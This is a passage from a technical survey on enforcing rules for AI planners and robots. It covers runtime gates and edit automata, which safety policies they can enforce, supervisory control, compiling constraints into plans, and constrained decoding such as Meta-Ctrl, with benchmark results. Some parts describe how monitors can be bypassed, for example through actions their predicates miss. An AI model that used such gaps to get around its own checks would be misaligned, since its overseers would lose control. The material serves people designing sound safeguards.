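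This procedure can only choose among the candidates it has. If every translation leaves out the second ward visit, comparing them will not reveal the omission. The procedure also doesn't check the predicates. Suppose "disinfect" becomes true when the robot enters the disinfection bay, although the cleaning cycle takes another minute. Every candidate formula uses the same predicate, and a trace written in predicates would list "disinfect" before "sterile room", so a careful reviewer would approve it. Somebody would have to watch the robot leave the bay before the cycle ends to find the error.

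## Which policies can be enforced by refusing actions

No gate for Rule D can be both sound and transparent, but a simple gate for Rule B can be both if the hospital has a correct formula for the rule and predicates that match what happens in the corridor.

### A three-state automaton for Rule B

A program can compile the formula for Rule B into an automaton with three states: clean, contaminated and violated. The automaton starts in "clean", and each action moves it to the state shown in the table.

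| Current state | Enter ward | Disinfect | Enter sterile room | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | contaminated | clean | clean | clean |
| contaminated | contaminated | clean | violated | contaminated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

No action leads out of "violated", because Rule B is a safety property.

The gate runs this automaton beside the planner. When the planner proposes an action, the gate looks up the next state. If that state is "violated", the gate refuses the action and the automaton stays in its current state. Otherwise the action goes ahead and the automaton moves to the next state. In the trace that distinguished the correct formula from the faulty one (ward, disinfect, sterile room, ward, sterile room), the first four actions take the automaton through contaminated, clean, clean and contaminated. The gate refuses the fifth, and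 the planner can propose disinfecting instead. The gate doesn't need to store the whole trace, because the current state records everything about the past that this rule depends on.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proposed running such automata beside a program. His example is a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this policy resembles the one for Rule B, except that no action corresponds to disinfecting, so a program that has read a file can never send messages again.

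Schneider also notes that this kind of enforcement assumes the monitored program cannot alter the automaton's state and the predicates cover every way of performing an action. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. If the sterile room has a service hatch and "enter sterile room" refers only to the main door, the gate will let a contaminated robot in through the hatch.

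### Why stopping a system enforces only safety properties

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a system's steps and stops the system just before a violation. Such a monitor does not know what the system will do later or what it might have done in other runs. This limits the policies it can enforce in three ways:

- The monitor sees one trace, so the policy must judge each trace on its own.
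- The system may halt at any moment, so the monitor must reject a partial trace that breaks the policy, even if a later step would have repaired it.
- The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every violating trace must have a finite beginning that already breaks the policy.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Rule D does not meet the second condition. Because the robot might halt before the confirmation, the monitor would have to reject every delivery, including those that would have been confirmed.

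A monitor can refuse every alternative to a required action, but it cannot make the action happen. In one of Schneider's examples, after a customer has paid, the automaton refuses every action by the seller except providing the service. The seller can no longer do other business first, but can still do nothing and keep the money. After each delivery, a similar gate for Rule D would refuse every action except confirming. It would stop the robot from going off to another job but could not make it confirm.

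Several of these monitors can run together and enforce all their policies, because in Schneider's setting stopping a program never violates a safety property. The courier, however, uses battery power even when it stands still, so Rule A and the fire-alarm rule could conflict although both are safety properties.

### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

A monitor that can do more than stop the system can enforce more policies. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls a monitor that can only stop a system a truncation automaton. An edit automaton can also suppress an action, so that the program carries on as if the action had happened, and insert actions the program never proposed.

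In the main example, a customer who takes apples from a market must pay for them, either before or after taking them. If the customer takes the apples first, the automaton holds that action back. If the customer pays next, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction. This rule is not a safety property, because a customer who takes apples violates it only until they pay. A truncation automaton would risk either letting a customer take apples without paying or stopping one who was about to pay.

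For runs that always end, Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished trace. The automaton holds actions back until the whole sequence so far complies, then releases them. Two years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to runs that may never end. For these runs, edit automata can enforce every renewal property that a program can check and that a system satisfies by doing nothing. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. A compliant infinite run therefore keeps reaching points at which the automaton can release the actions it has held back. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

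Rule D is a renewal property if the robot makes one delivery at a time, because the automaton can release actions at every confirmation, but not if deliveries overlap. Suppose the robot always makes its next delivery before the previous one is confirmed: deliver 1, deliver 2, confirm 1, deliver 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every delivery is eventually confirmed, but after the first action at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues make the same argument about programs that open and close files or other resources.

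Even with one delivery at a time, holding back a physical package makes little sense, because the robot would have to keep the medicine until a nurse confirmed receiving it. The 2005 paper describes the same limit for e-mail, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

Holding back actions works when nobody outside the system has to react in the meantime. For example, before the robot starts a complete plan, the layer can check the whole plan for any rule that a program can test, such as "every delivery step has a confirmation step after it". RoboGuard has this advantage because it checks whole plans. But the confirmation may still fail when the robot attempts it. In a simulator that stands in for the real world, an operator can also undo a delivery by restoring a saved state.

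The layer can also enforce Rule D by inserting actions. The 2003 paper gives the example of the San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding and may harmlessly show it twice. The automaton can insert "show ticket" for every passenger who boards without having shown one. Similarly, if the robot can confirm a delivery just by sending a message, and a duplicate does no harm, the layer can insert that message immediately after each delivery. This doesn't work if the confirmation requires a nurse's signature, because a layer cannot insert an action that depends on a password, key or signature it does not have.

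Being able to suppress or insert actions also makes policies harder to write. Cassar (2018) points out in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* that anyone who specifies a rule directly as an edit automaton has to decide which actions to suppress or insert, as well as which behaviour to forbid.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

Many planners need the result of one action before they can choose the next. An office agent has to see what a search returned, and a robot has to see whether a door opened. The layer therefore can't wait for later actions before it releases an earlier one. Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2003 that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if it must release each action of a compliant trace before it sees the next and the program may propose any sequence of actions.

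Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint from July 2026, develops this result for agents that call tools. The theorem rests on these premises:

- Actions carry data, such as a recipient and an amount, and there may be infinitely many possible values.
- Nobody can recall an action once the gate has let it through. The gate sees the trace so far and the proposed action, and must allow, block or replace that action immediately.
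- Blocking an action has no effect on the world.
- The gate's predicates are always right. If it asks whether a recipient is on the approved list, it gets the true answer.
- The gate must be sound whatever the planner proposes. It must also be transparent at every step, so each action of a compliant trace passes unaltered as soon as the planner proposes it.
- The gate is a deterministic automaton from a chosen class. It has a finite number of states, some registers that each remember one value, and counters, and the class determines which tests it may perform on them.
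- The policy permits at least one trace.

A permitted prefix is a partial trace that still has some compliant continuation. Ray proves that a gate of the chosen class can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same class can recognise the policy's permitted prefixes.

Ray proves the "if" direction by building the gate from the automaton, much like the gate for Rule B. The gate runs the automaton and refuses exactly the actions that would turn a permitted prefix into a forbidden one. It is sound because a trace can violate a safety property only if it contains such an action, and transparent because a compliant trace never contains one.

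The "only if" direction is proved by contradiction. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a violating trace that, if cut off after any step, could still be continued in a compliant way. For Rule D, an example is a delivery followed by waiting forever. Let the planner propose this trace one step at a time. At each step, the gate's input is the same as in some compliant trace with the same beginning, such as one in which the confirmation comes next. Transparency requires the gate to allow the step in the compliant trace, so it must allow it here too. The gate therefore allows the whole violating trace, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that randomizing the gate's decisions does not avoid this result.

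Finally, the gate's own class of automata can recognise the permitted prefixes, because the gate itself can. A partial trace is a permitted prefix exactly when the gate, given that trace, neither blocks nor replaces any of its actions.

Ray illustrates the limit with the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, which has the same form as Rule D. When the courier proposes a delivery, the gate has to decide at once:

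- If it allows the delivery, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take back the medicine.
- If it blocks the delivery, it spoils a trace in which the confirmation would have followed a minute later.
- If it replaces the delivery with a different action, it also spoils that trace. Replacing it with an equivalent delivery has the same problem as allowing it.

Ray does not claim that the limit to safety properties is new. The theorem adds coverage of actions with unlimited data and gates that rely on outside predicates, and it matches each class of gates to the policies it can enforce. The proof is short and easy to follow, so the main question for a designer is whether the premises hold.

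The premises do not all hold for the courier. Refusing a move drains a unit of the robot's battery, so blocking affects the world. This matters a great deal for Rule A but not for Rule B. In software, the premise about predicates often fails. For example, whether an e-mail contains personal data is a matter of judgement. Ray has separate statistical results for gates that depend on such judgements.

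A designer can also give up one of the theorem's demands. A gate that refuses all deliveries enforces Rule D but is not transparent. Alternatively, the designer can restrict what the planner can propose. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system that edits every program beforehand so that it closes its files before exiting. A monitor can then safely let a program open a file, because the program will close it later. If a designer could guarantee that the courier's planner always follows a delivery with a successful confirmation, a gate could likewise allow the delivery.

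### Whether a policy can ever block anything

Someone who writes a long policy may want to check whether it can ever block an action, because a policy that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can check this for every policy if the policy language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that blocks an action only if a given program halts. Checking whether that policy can ever block an action would require determining whether the program halts, which no general method can do.

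The gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to update the counters and check the next state for each action. But the policy author no longer has a general way to find out in advance whether a policy is empty.

A spending cap is much easier to analyse. Suppose an agent may transfer at most 500 dollars a day to any one recipient, in whole dollars. A recipient's total for the day can only rise, and the rule compares it only with 500, so the checker needs to distinguish just 502 cases: the totals from 0 to 500, and "more than 500". The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, because each has a separate total, and if any recipient's total can exceed the cap, it can do so with that recipient considered alone.

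The counters never need resetting, because each combination of recipient and day has its own counter. A trusted clock has to supply the date, or the agent could claim that a new day had begun. The rule permits a transfer of 500 dollars just before midnight and another just after.

Ray proves that a checker can analyse policies of this kind in PSPACE, so its memory use grows at most polynomially with the policy's length, though its running time may grow exponentially. The same fragment covers rules that require a login before access, forbid messages after the user has withdrawn permission, or set fixed quotas for the whole system. It excludes rules that compare one counter with another, such as "never pay out more than has come in". Ray notes that allowing them can make the problem undecidable again, even if the counters only go up.

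### Events a layer can observe but not prevent

The gate in Ray's theorem can refuse any action in the trace. But a robot's trace also contains events that no gate can prevent, such as a patient stepping into the corridor or a fire alarm going off. Supervisory control theory covers such events. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed it in the 1980s for systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as production lines. It separates controllable events, which a supervisor (the theory's name for the constraint layer) can prevent, from uncontrollable ones, which it cannot.

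Let L be the set of partial traces that the system can produce, and K the set of those that the policy permits. Every beginning of a trace in K must also be in K. A supervisor that sees every event can permit exactly the traces in K only if the following condition holds:

For every trace s in K and every uncontrollable event u, if su is in L, then su is in K.

Here su is the trace s followed by the event u. The condition means that an uncontrollable event never leads from permitted to forbidden behaviour. If the condition fails, the supervisor instead enforces the largest subset of K for which it holds. The result is still sound, but it excludes some compliant traces, because the supervisor has to refuse harmless actions that might be followed by a harmful event. If the subset is empty, no supervisor can enforce the policy.

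Suppose a patient can contaminate the courier by touching it. If this happens in the corridor, the layer can set the automaton for Rule B to "contaminated" and refuse entry to the sterile room until the courier has disinfected. The layer can still enforce the rule because it controls the action that would violate it. A stricter rule might forbid a contaminated courier from ever being inside the sterile room. If a patient touches the courier while it is in there, the layer can detect the violation but cannot prevent it. To enforce the stricter rule, the layer would have to keep the courier out whenever a patient might touch it inside, which would also block many visits in which no patient would have touched it.

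Basin, Jugé and colleagues made the same distinction for Schneider's monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They compared two policies in a system whose clock ticks once per time unit. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor cannot prevent failures or ticks, but it can enforce this policy by counting ticks and refusing logins. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the system still complies. A fourth tick would violate the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent it because shutting the system down does not stop the clock.

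Both policies are safety properties, so being a safety property is not enough to make a policy enforceable, though it is necessary. Basin and colleagues add the condition that every violation must happen at an event the monitor can prevent. A program can check this condition for policies written as finite automata, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. No program can check it for every policy written as a context-free grammar, which can describe brackets nested to any depth.

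### Deadlines in place of "eventually"

The twenty-step version of Rule D is a safety property, but whether a gate can enforce it depends on what counts as a step and who confirms.

Schneider noted that a monitor can enforce a limit on the number of execution steps by stopping the program before it reaches the limit, but cannot enforce a limit in seconds. In the courier example, waiting also counts as a step, so the deadline behaves like a limit in seconds and halting the robot doesn't help. If only the robot's actions counted as steps, a gate could comply with the deadline by halting the robot after nineteen steps without a confirmation. The delivery would then never be confirmed, which is not what the hospital wanted, but the rule would not be violated.

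If the robot can confirm its own deliveries, a better option is for the gate to replace the planner's proposed action with "confirm" when the twentieth step arrives without a confirmation. This is sound as long as the message always gets through. It is also transparent with respect to the deadline rule, because in a compliant trace the robot has either confirmed already or is about to, but not with respect to the original Rule D, which permits a confirmation an hour later.

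If a nurse has to confirm a delivery, the layer can only wait. The hospital can instead look for a rule that only the robot's actions can violate. For example, it could forbid the robot to start another delivery until a nurse has confirmed the last one. A gate can enforce this with an automaton much like the one for Rule B, so there will never be more than one unconfirmed delivery. Alternatively, the robot could keep its compartment locked until a nurse has signed. No medicine would leave the robot without a signature, but nurses would have to sign for medicine they had not yet seen.

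### Rules about more than one trace

These monitors cannot enforce some rules because no single trace can violate them. Suppose the hospital does not want visitors to learn from the courier's movements what it is carrying. The robot carries either morphine or bandages, and it chooses the left or right side of the corridor at random, whatever the load. There are four possible traces, and a visitor who sees only which side the robot is on learns nothing about the load. This rule is an example of non-interference, which requires that one user's secret choices not affect what another user can observe.

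Now suppose the hospital also forbids the robot from carrying morphine on the left side, where visitors sit. A gate can enforce this by refusing that combination. But a visitor who sees the robot on the left and knows which traces are possible can now infer that it is not carrying morphine. The visitor could not infer this from any one of the three remaining traces alone.

A hyperproperty is a rule about a whole set of traces. Schneider points out that removing traces from a set can never break a safety property but can break a rule about information flow. A gate can therefore cause a leak by correctly enforcing another rule. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* notes that monitors cannot enforce non-interference in general. Other hyperproperties concern statistics over many runs, such as Ligatti and colleagues' example of requiring a system's cryptographic keys to be evenly distributed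 across all its executions.

The usual workaround is a stricter rule about single traces that prevents the leak. The hospital could require the robot to keep to the right whatever it carries. A gate can enforce that rule, and observers then can't infer the robot's cargo from its position, but the robot can no longer use the left side even for bandages. Rules based on "secret" labels, like the Datalog rule against leaks, are also sometimes stricter than necessary. They may block a message because it was computed from secret data, even if different data would have produced the same message.

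Schneider's monitors have no access to alternative runs, and in 2000 he left open how much more a mechanism with such access could enforce. A layer with a simulator has some access. Before the robot sets out, the layer can simulate the trip once with morphine and once with bandages, using the same random choices, and compare what a visitor would see. A difference would indicate a possible leak, but finding none in a few pairs of runs would not rule one out.

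## Planners that cannot produce a forbidden plan

A gate acts only once the planner has proposed an action. A designer who can change the planning problem, or how the planner picks its next action, can instead prevent it from producing forbidden plans. This is simplest with a search program, because its plans satisfy any rule the designer can express through preconditions and goals.

### Compiling a forbidden sequence into the problem

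In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) rewrites planning problems this way so that users can question a plan. If a user asks why the plan contains a certain action, the method rules that action out, runs the planner again and compares the two plans. In the main example, a car must travel at least 30 units and halt within 50 units of time. "Accelerate" raises the car's acceleration by one, "decelerate" lowers it by one, and "stop" ends the trip once the speed is zero. The planner's first plan is accelerate, decelerate, decelerate, stop.

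Banning an action only requires deleting it from the problem. To allow fewer than n uses of an action, Sarwar adds a counter that goes up with each use and a goal that the counter be below n. The planner found no plan for the car when "decelerate" was banned or limited to one use.

Forbidding a sequence requires a counter that records how much of the sequence has just occurred. Suppose a car must never decelerate twice in a row, and a counter c starts at 0. "Decelerate" gets an extra precondition, c = 0, and an extra effect that sets c to 1. Every other action gets an effect that sets c back to 0. After one deceleration, a second is impossible until the car has done something else.

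For longer sequences, Sarwar makes two copies of most of their actions. One copy applies when the action continues the forbidden sequence, and it raises the counter. The other applies when the action comes out of order, and it resets the counter. The last action has only the second kind of copy, so no plan that completes the sequence can solve the rewritten problem, and the planner cannot return one.

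The reset is easy to get wrong. Sarwar's counter starts at −1 and can begin counting only from there, but every reset sets it to 0, so it cannot start again after a reset. The rewritten problem therefore blocks "decelerate, decelerate" directly after the opening "accelerate", but it allows the plan accelerate, decelerate, accelerate, decelerate, decelerate, stop. That is enough for Sarwar's purpose, which is to find a plan that differs from the original, but not for a safety rule. Banning the sequence everywhere would leave the car with no plan, because after accelerating it needs one deceleration to stop gaining speed and another to begin slowing down, and accelerating in between would undo the first.

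*A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving* (2022) gives a construction that catches a forbidden sequence wherever it starts. Here the sequence consists of partial descriptions of states, p₀ to p_L, and the compiler adds one yes-or-no marker for each, b₀ to b_L. Every action then updates the markers:

- If p₀ holds after the action, b₀ turns on.
- If a marker was on and the next description in the sequence now holds, that marker turns off and the next one turns on.
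- If a marker was on and the next description does not hold, the marker turns off.

The goal requires b_L to be off, and no action turns it off, so a plan that completes the sequence can no longer reach the goal.

A compiler can treat an LTL formula similarly, by adding the state of the formula's automaton to the planning problem and making each action update it. For Rule B, that state is the "contaminated" predicate. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) compiles temporal-logic rules for robots that must plan their actions and physical movements together.

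One drawback of compilation is that when the planner finds no plan, the user may be unable to tell whether the rule excludes every plan or the planner missed one. Sarwar's problems mix discrete actions with continuous quantities such as speed, and no program can solve all problems of this kind. Sarwar adds a separate analysis that tries to prove that no plan exists within a given bound.

Search can also be slow. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave two established planners 41 BlocksWorld problems with 10 to 50 blocks. The planners reached the 300-second time limit on many of the larger problems.

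### Masking a language model's next token

A language model does not search. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding program picks one. The simplest form of constrained decoding, called token masking, intervenes between those two operations:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. A parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens after which a valid output is still possible.
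3. The decoding program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The program picks a token from what remains, and the cycle repeats.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) shows that grammar-constrained decoding works with any method of choosing tokens and any model whose token probabilities the program can access. At the time, this excluded OpenAI's models.

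Masking usually enforces a grammar, such as the format of a list of commands. SELP, a planner for drones and robot arms by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, uses it to enforce rules about the order of actions. One language model translates the user's rules into an LTL formula, which SELP compiles into an automaton. A second language model then writes the plan one action at a time. After each proposed action, SELP checks whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state. If it can't, SELP sets that action's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.

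In one example, the rule is "do not visit A before B", and the model gives a probability of 0.75 to visiting A first, 0.19 to B and 0.04 to D. Visiting A first would violate the rule, so its probability drops to zero. The probabilities of B and D rise to 0.76 and 0.16, and the ratio between them stays the same.

Wu and colleagues tested SELP on 500 tasks in each of two simulated settings, one where a drone visits rooms in a building and one where a robot arm moves coloured blocks into boxes. Each task had one to five rules. The table gives the share of plans that satisfied the whole specification and the average planning time.

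| Set-up | Drone: compliant | Drone: seconds | Arm: compliant | Arm: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 37.6% | 2.2 | 30.8% | 4.1 |
| Safety chip | 84.4% | 28.1 | 73.2% | 52.3 |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 140.7 | 74.0% | 138.5 |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 2.9 | 69.6% | 3.5 |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 | 93.6% | 7.6 |

The exhaustive search scored lower than SELP because it often ran out of time. SELP's planner is Llama2-7b, a small model that the researchers had trained on tens of thousands of good plans for the same kinds of task, which is why it did far better than GPT-4 even without the mask. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current model would probably need less help.

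The mask raised compliance by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. Compliant drone plans took about 8% longer to carry out with the mask than without it, because the mask sometimes steered the planner away from its fastest routes.

A mask of this kind never lets through a plan that violates its formula, but 4.8% of the drone plans and 6.4% of the arm plans still failed. Some of these failures occurred because the translator produced a wrong formula, which happened for 2.0% of the drone tasks and 4.8% of the arm tasks. Wu and colleagues do not say what caused the rest, though they also count a plan that takes longer than 300 seconds as a failure.

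### How masking distorts a model's choices

A mask removes an action only if compliance would be impossible afterward. It does not lower the probability of an action that leaves compliance possible but unlikely.

Suppose the courier has deliveries for the ward and for the sterile room. The model starts with the ward with probability 0.9 and with the sterile room with probability 0.1. Without constraints, a plan that starts with the ward is compliant with probability only 0.1, because the model usually leaves out disinfection. A plan that starts with the sterile room is compliant with probability 0.9.

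| First delivery | Chosen by the model | Compliant afterwards | Chosen and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Sterile room | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

With masking, the courier still starts with the ward 90% of the time, because it can always disinfect later. When the model then selects a move into the sterile room, the mask blocks it, and the model has to select an action with a lower probability. The courier may disinfect next, or it may move along the corridor first. The finished plan complies with Rule B, but it may be one that the model would hardly ever produce without the mask.

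The alternative is to condition on compliance, which means calculating the probability of each first delivery among only the compliant plans. Out of 100 unconstrained plans, 90 start with the ward and ten start with the sterile room. Nine plans in each group comply, so each first delivery has a probability of 50%.

A third system might generate a complete plan, check it and refuse it if it breaks the rule. Only 18% of plans would pass, and the courier would otherwise have no plan. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, make the same point about filters on coding agents, which turn the probability of blocked actions into refusals instead of redistributing it among the permitted actions. A system that kept generating plans until one passed would reproduce the 50–50 split, after five or six attempts on average. If the model never wrote a compliant plan, that system would never finish.

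*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar allows only zeros in a string that starts with 0. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model writes 00000 half of the time, because its first digit is 0 half of the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

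Both methods are sound if the automaton or grammar is correct. The distortion affects the quality of the plans, because a model's probabilities encode what it has learned about sensible plans.

### Weighing each token by its prospects

Conditioning leads to a simple formula. Let x be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and α the event that the finished output satisfies the constraint. The definition of conditional probability gives

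p(v | x, α) = p(v and α | x) / p(α | x).

The numerator is the probability that the model picks v, times the probability that the output ends up compliant once v is in place:

p(v | x, α) = p(v | x) × p(α | x, v) / p(α | x).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. For the ward, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the formula and calls p(α | x, v), viewed as a function of the text, the survival probability. Masking amounts to replacing this factor with 1 whenever it is above zero.

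The survival probability is the hard part to compute, because an exact value requires adding up the probabilities of all compliant ways to finish the text. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this generally impractical. Ctrl-G, a system from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), estimates the probability using a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is much simpler than the language model and is trained to imitate it. The HMM has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it moves to a new hidden state at random and then emits a token that depends on that state.

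The constraint takes the form of an automaton that reads tokens. Both the HMM and the automaton have finitely many states, so a program can compute the chance of compliance for every combination of the two, working backwards from the end of the text. Let V(k, h, q) be the chance that k more tokens will take the automaton from state q to an accepting state if the HMM is now in hidden state h. With no tokens left, V(0, h, q) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. For k tokens,

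V(k, h, q) = Σ P(h′ | h) × P(v | h′) × V(k − 1, h′, q′),

where the sum runs over every next hidden state h′ and every token v, and q′ is the automaton's state after reading v. The computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, the size of the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. While the language model writes, the program looks up these values, averages them over the hidden states that fit the text so far, and multiplies each token's probability by the result.

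The guarantee holds even if the HMM approximates the language model poorly. If no continuation after a token satisfies the constraint, every term in the sum is zero and the token gets zero weight. A poor HMM only changes the relative weights of tokens that can still lead to compliance. If it estimated the courier's chance of complying as 0.2 after the ward and 0.8 after the sterile room, the courier would start with the ward 69% of the time instead of 50%, and every plan would still comply.

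### Meta-Ctrl: separate automata for format and action order

The early tests of Ctrl-G used small automata for constraints such as a required keyword or a fixed length. A household robot's plan has to satisfy much more complex constraints. Its text must follow a format, and its actions must be possible in the order given. For example, a robot cannot put a plate in a closed dishwasher. A single automaton that reads tokens has to track both its position in the text and the condition of every object in the room, so the number of states needed for one is multiplied by the number needed for the other. For a typical task in the household simulator VirtualHome, this automaton has 350 million states and needs 107 terabytes of memory.

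*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping two automata. The first reads tokens and accepts only well-formed commands about objects in the scene. The second reads whole actions and tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, which containers are open and how much of the goal it has achieved. It rejects any action whose precondition fails, and it accepts a plan only once the goals hold. Between the two, a parser turns each finished command, such as `{"GRAB":["plate"]}`, into a single action. The numbers of states add instead of multiplying, which leaves 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

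In principle, the split loses no accuracy. The format permits exactly one way to spell each sequence of actions in tokens, so the spelling adds no information about whether the rest of the plan will satisfy the action rules. When the model has written only part of a command, the decoding program considers every action that the command could still become:

p(α | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) × p(format | x, a) × p(action rules | earlier actions, a)

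If the text so far is "PUT", the action could be putting something into a container or back onto a surface. The program weighs each possibility by the probability that the model will complete the text that way and the probability that a plan containing that action will succeed. A hidden Markov model (HMM) estimates these probabilities at each level.

The rules in this study are physical preconditions and goals, so Meta-Ctrl prevents the planner from attempting impossible actions but not from taking possible actions that a policy forbids. The same mechanism could enforce Rule B, because the second automaton could track "contaminated" as another fact.

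### Executable plans and successful plans

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl on 100 household tasks from the Watch-And-Help benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A plan counts as executable if the simulator can carry out all its actions, and as successful if it also achieves the whole goal.

| Set-up | Executable plans | Successful plans | Subgoals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
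| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| With the format automaton | 1% | 0% | 3.7% |
| With both automata | 100% | 47% | 70.5% |

The format automaton barely helped, because the model's commands were already mostly well formed. The model's mistakes were in the order of actions. ProgPrompt, an older prompting method, failed in the same way on these tasks. Of its 100 plans, 60 failed when the robot tried to grab something, typically because its hands were full or the object was out of reach, and another 31 failed when it tried to put something down.

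The 53 unsuccessful plans are harder to explain. The second automaton contains the goals as well as the preconditions, so every plan it accepts should succeed under its model of the task. Yidou-Weng and colleagues do not break these failures down. When a task is impossible under the automaton, the system falls back on the format rules alone. This can explain few of the failures, because plans made under those rules alone almost never ran. The most likely cause is a difference between the goals in the automaton and those the benchmark scores. The automaton leaves out some goals and may represent others imperfectly.

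The paper does explain a similar gap on another benchmark, BEHAVIOR, where executable plans rose from 16% to 89% with Llama 3 8B but successful ones rose only from 10% to 34%. Unlike VirtualHome prompts, BEHAVIOR prompts don't list each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug. A program can read 82% of the relevant preconditions from a VirtualHome prompt but only 24% from a BEHAVIOR prompt. For the remaining BEHAVIOR preconditions, the researchers used the benchmark's published catalogue of objects and a few general rules, but these still left out much of the information needed to reach the goal.

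Another experiment separates the contributions of the automata, the mask and the weighting on 342 VirtualHome tasks. All the language-model rows use Llama 3 8B.

| Set-up | Executable | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Language model, mask from the format automaton | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Search with the action automaton, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Language model, mask from both automata | 87.5% | 81.7% |
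| Language model, weighting with an untrained HMM | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Language model, weighting with a trained HMM | 97.7% | 90.4% |

The second row shows the worst result of masking. The model wrote the shortest well-formed plan it could, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. In a related test, the task was to turn on a light, but the output stated only that the person was next to the light, which was already true.

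With the same rules, weighting beat masking by about nine points. But most of the success came from the automata, since a plain search through them, with no language model, succeeded on 83.8% of the tasks. Training the HMM to imitate the language model made no difference here. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trace this to actions that are necessary but rare. "Plug in" never occurred in about a hundred million tokens of the model's own output, so an HMM trained to imitate the model gives a low probability to any plan that needs it. Exact conditioning preserves this bias, but an untrained HMM doesn't have it because it gives all actions equal probability.

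Larger models depend less on the constraints. On these VirtualHome tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 87.9% of the time without constraints, close to the small model's 90.4% with them. On the BEHAVIOR tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 84%, compared with 34% for the constrained Llama.

### When the action model is wrong

If the rules in Meta-Ctrl's automata are too strict, a possible task can look impossible. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues checked their BEHAVIOR rules against the benchmark's 100 reference plans, the rules rejected 17, each because of a single action. One rule treats buckets and baskets as having no lid, but some reference plans open them.

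In these cases the system drops the action rules and keeps only the format rules. This may be sensible in a benchmark, where an imperfect plan can still earn credit. It would be the wrong default for a safety policy, because it removes the policy whenever the layer can't find a compliant plan. A hospital would want the courier to report that it has no permitted plan and wait at the dock.

Rules can also be incomplete or fail to match the environment where the plan runs. In four VirtualHome tasks, the prompt listed "plug in" as an available action, but the simulator rejected it. Conventional planners are just as vulnerable to such mismatches. The researchers gave such a planner the benchmark's full description of the actions, which contained more information than their automata did. It found a plan for nearly every problem, but only 47.2% of its plans succeeded in VirtualHome and 13% in BEHAVIOR.

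On a real robot, the action model also depends on perception. Meta-Ctrl was tested on a tabletop arm that used a camera to estimate the state of the scene. Over three tasks with 20 attempts each, all 60 plans satisfied the encoded rules, compared with three of 60 for the unconstrained model. The arm completed the task in 51 of the 60 attempts. The vision system misjudged the scene in four of the other nine, and the arm failed to carry out the physical actions in five.

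This method cannot enforce constraints that need unlimited memory, because its automata have finitely many states. The tests also limited plans to 40 actions, which was enough for all but one of the 880 tasks in the four main test sets. Generating each token took about as long as it did without constraints, and building the automata added about three seconds per task.

### Training a planner with a verifier's reward

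In SLoSa, Xu and colleagues train small language models to write compliant plans instead of changing the models' output. The training uses a verifier, a program that checks a finished plan against a formal description of the task. The rules are PDDL3 constraints, such as requiring one nut to be tightened before another.

They build the training problems so that the rules matter. A conventional planner first solves a problem without any rule. The researchers then add a rule and keep the problem only if the old plan breaks it and the planner can find another plan that does not. The language model learns to imitate these verified plans. In a second stage, it writes four plans for each problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. The scores are:

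| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The verifier cannot read the plan | −1 |
| An action is impossible | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| The plan breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
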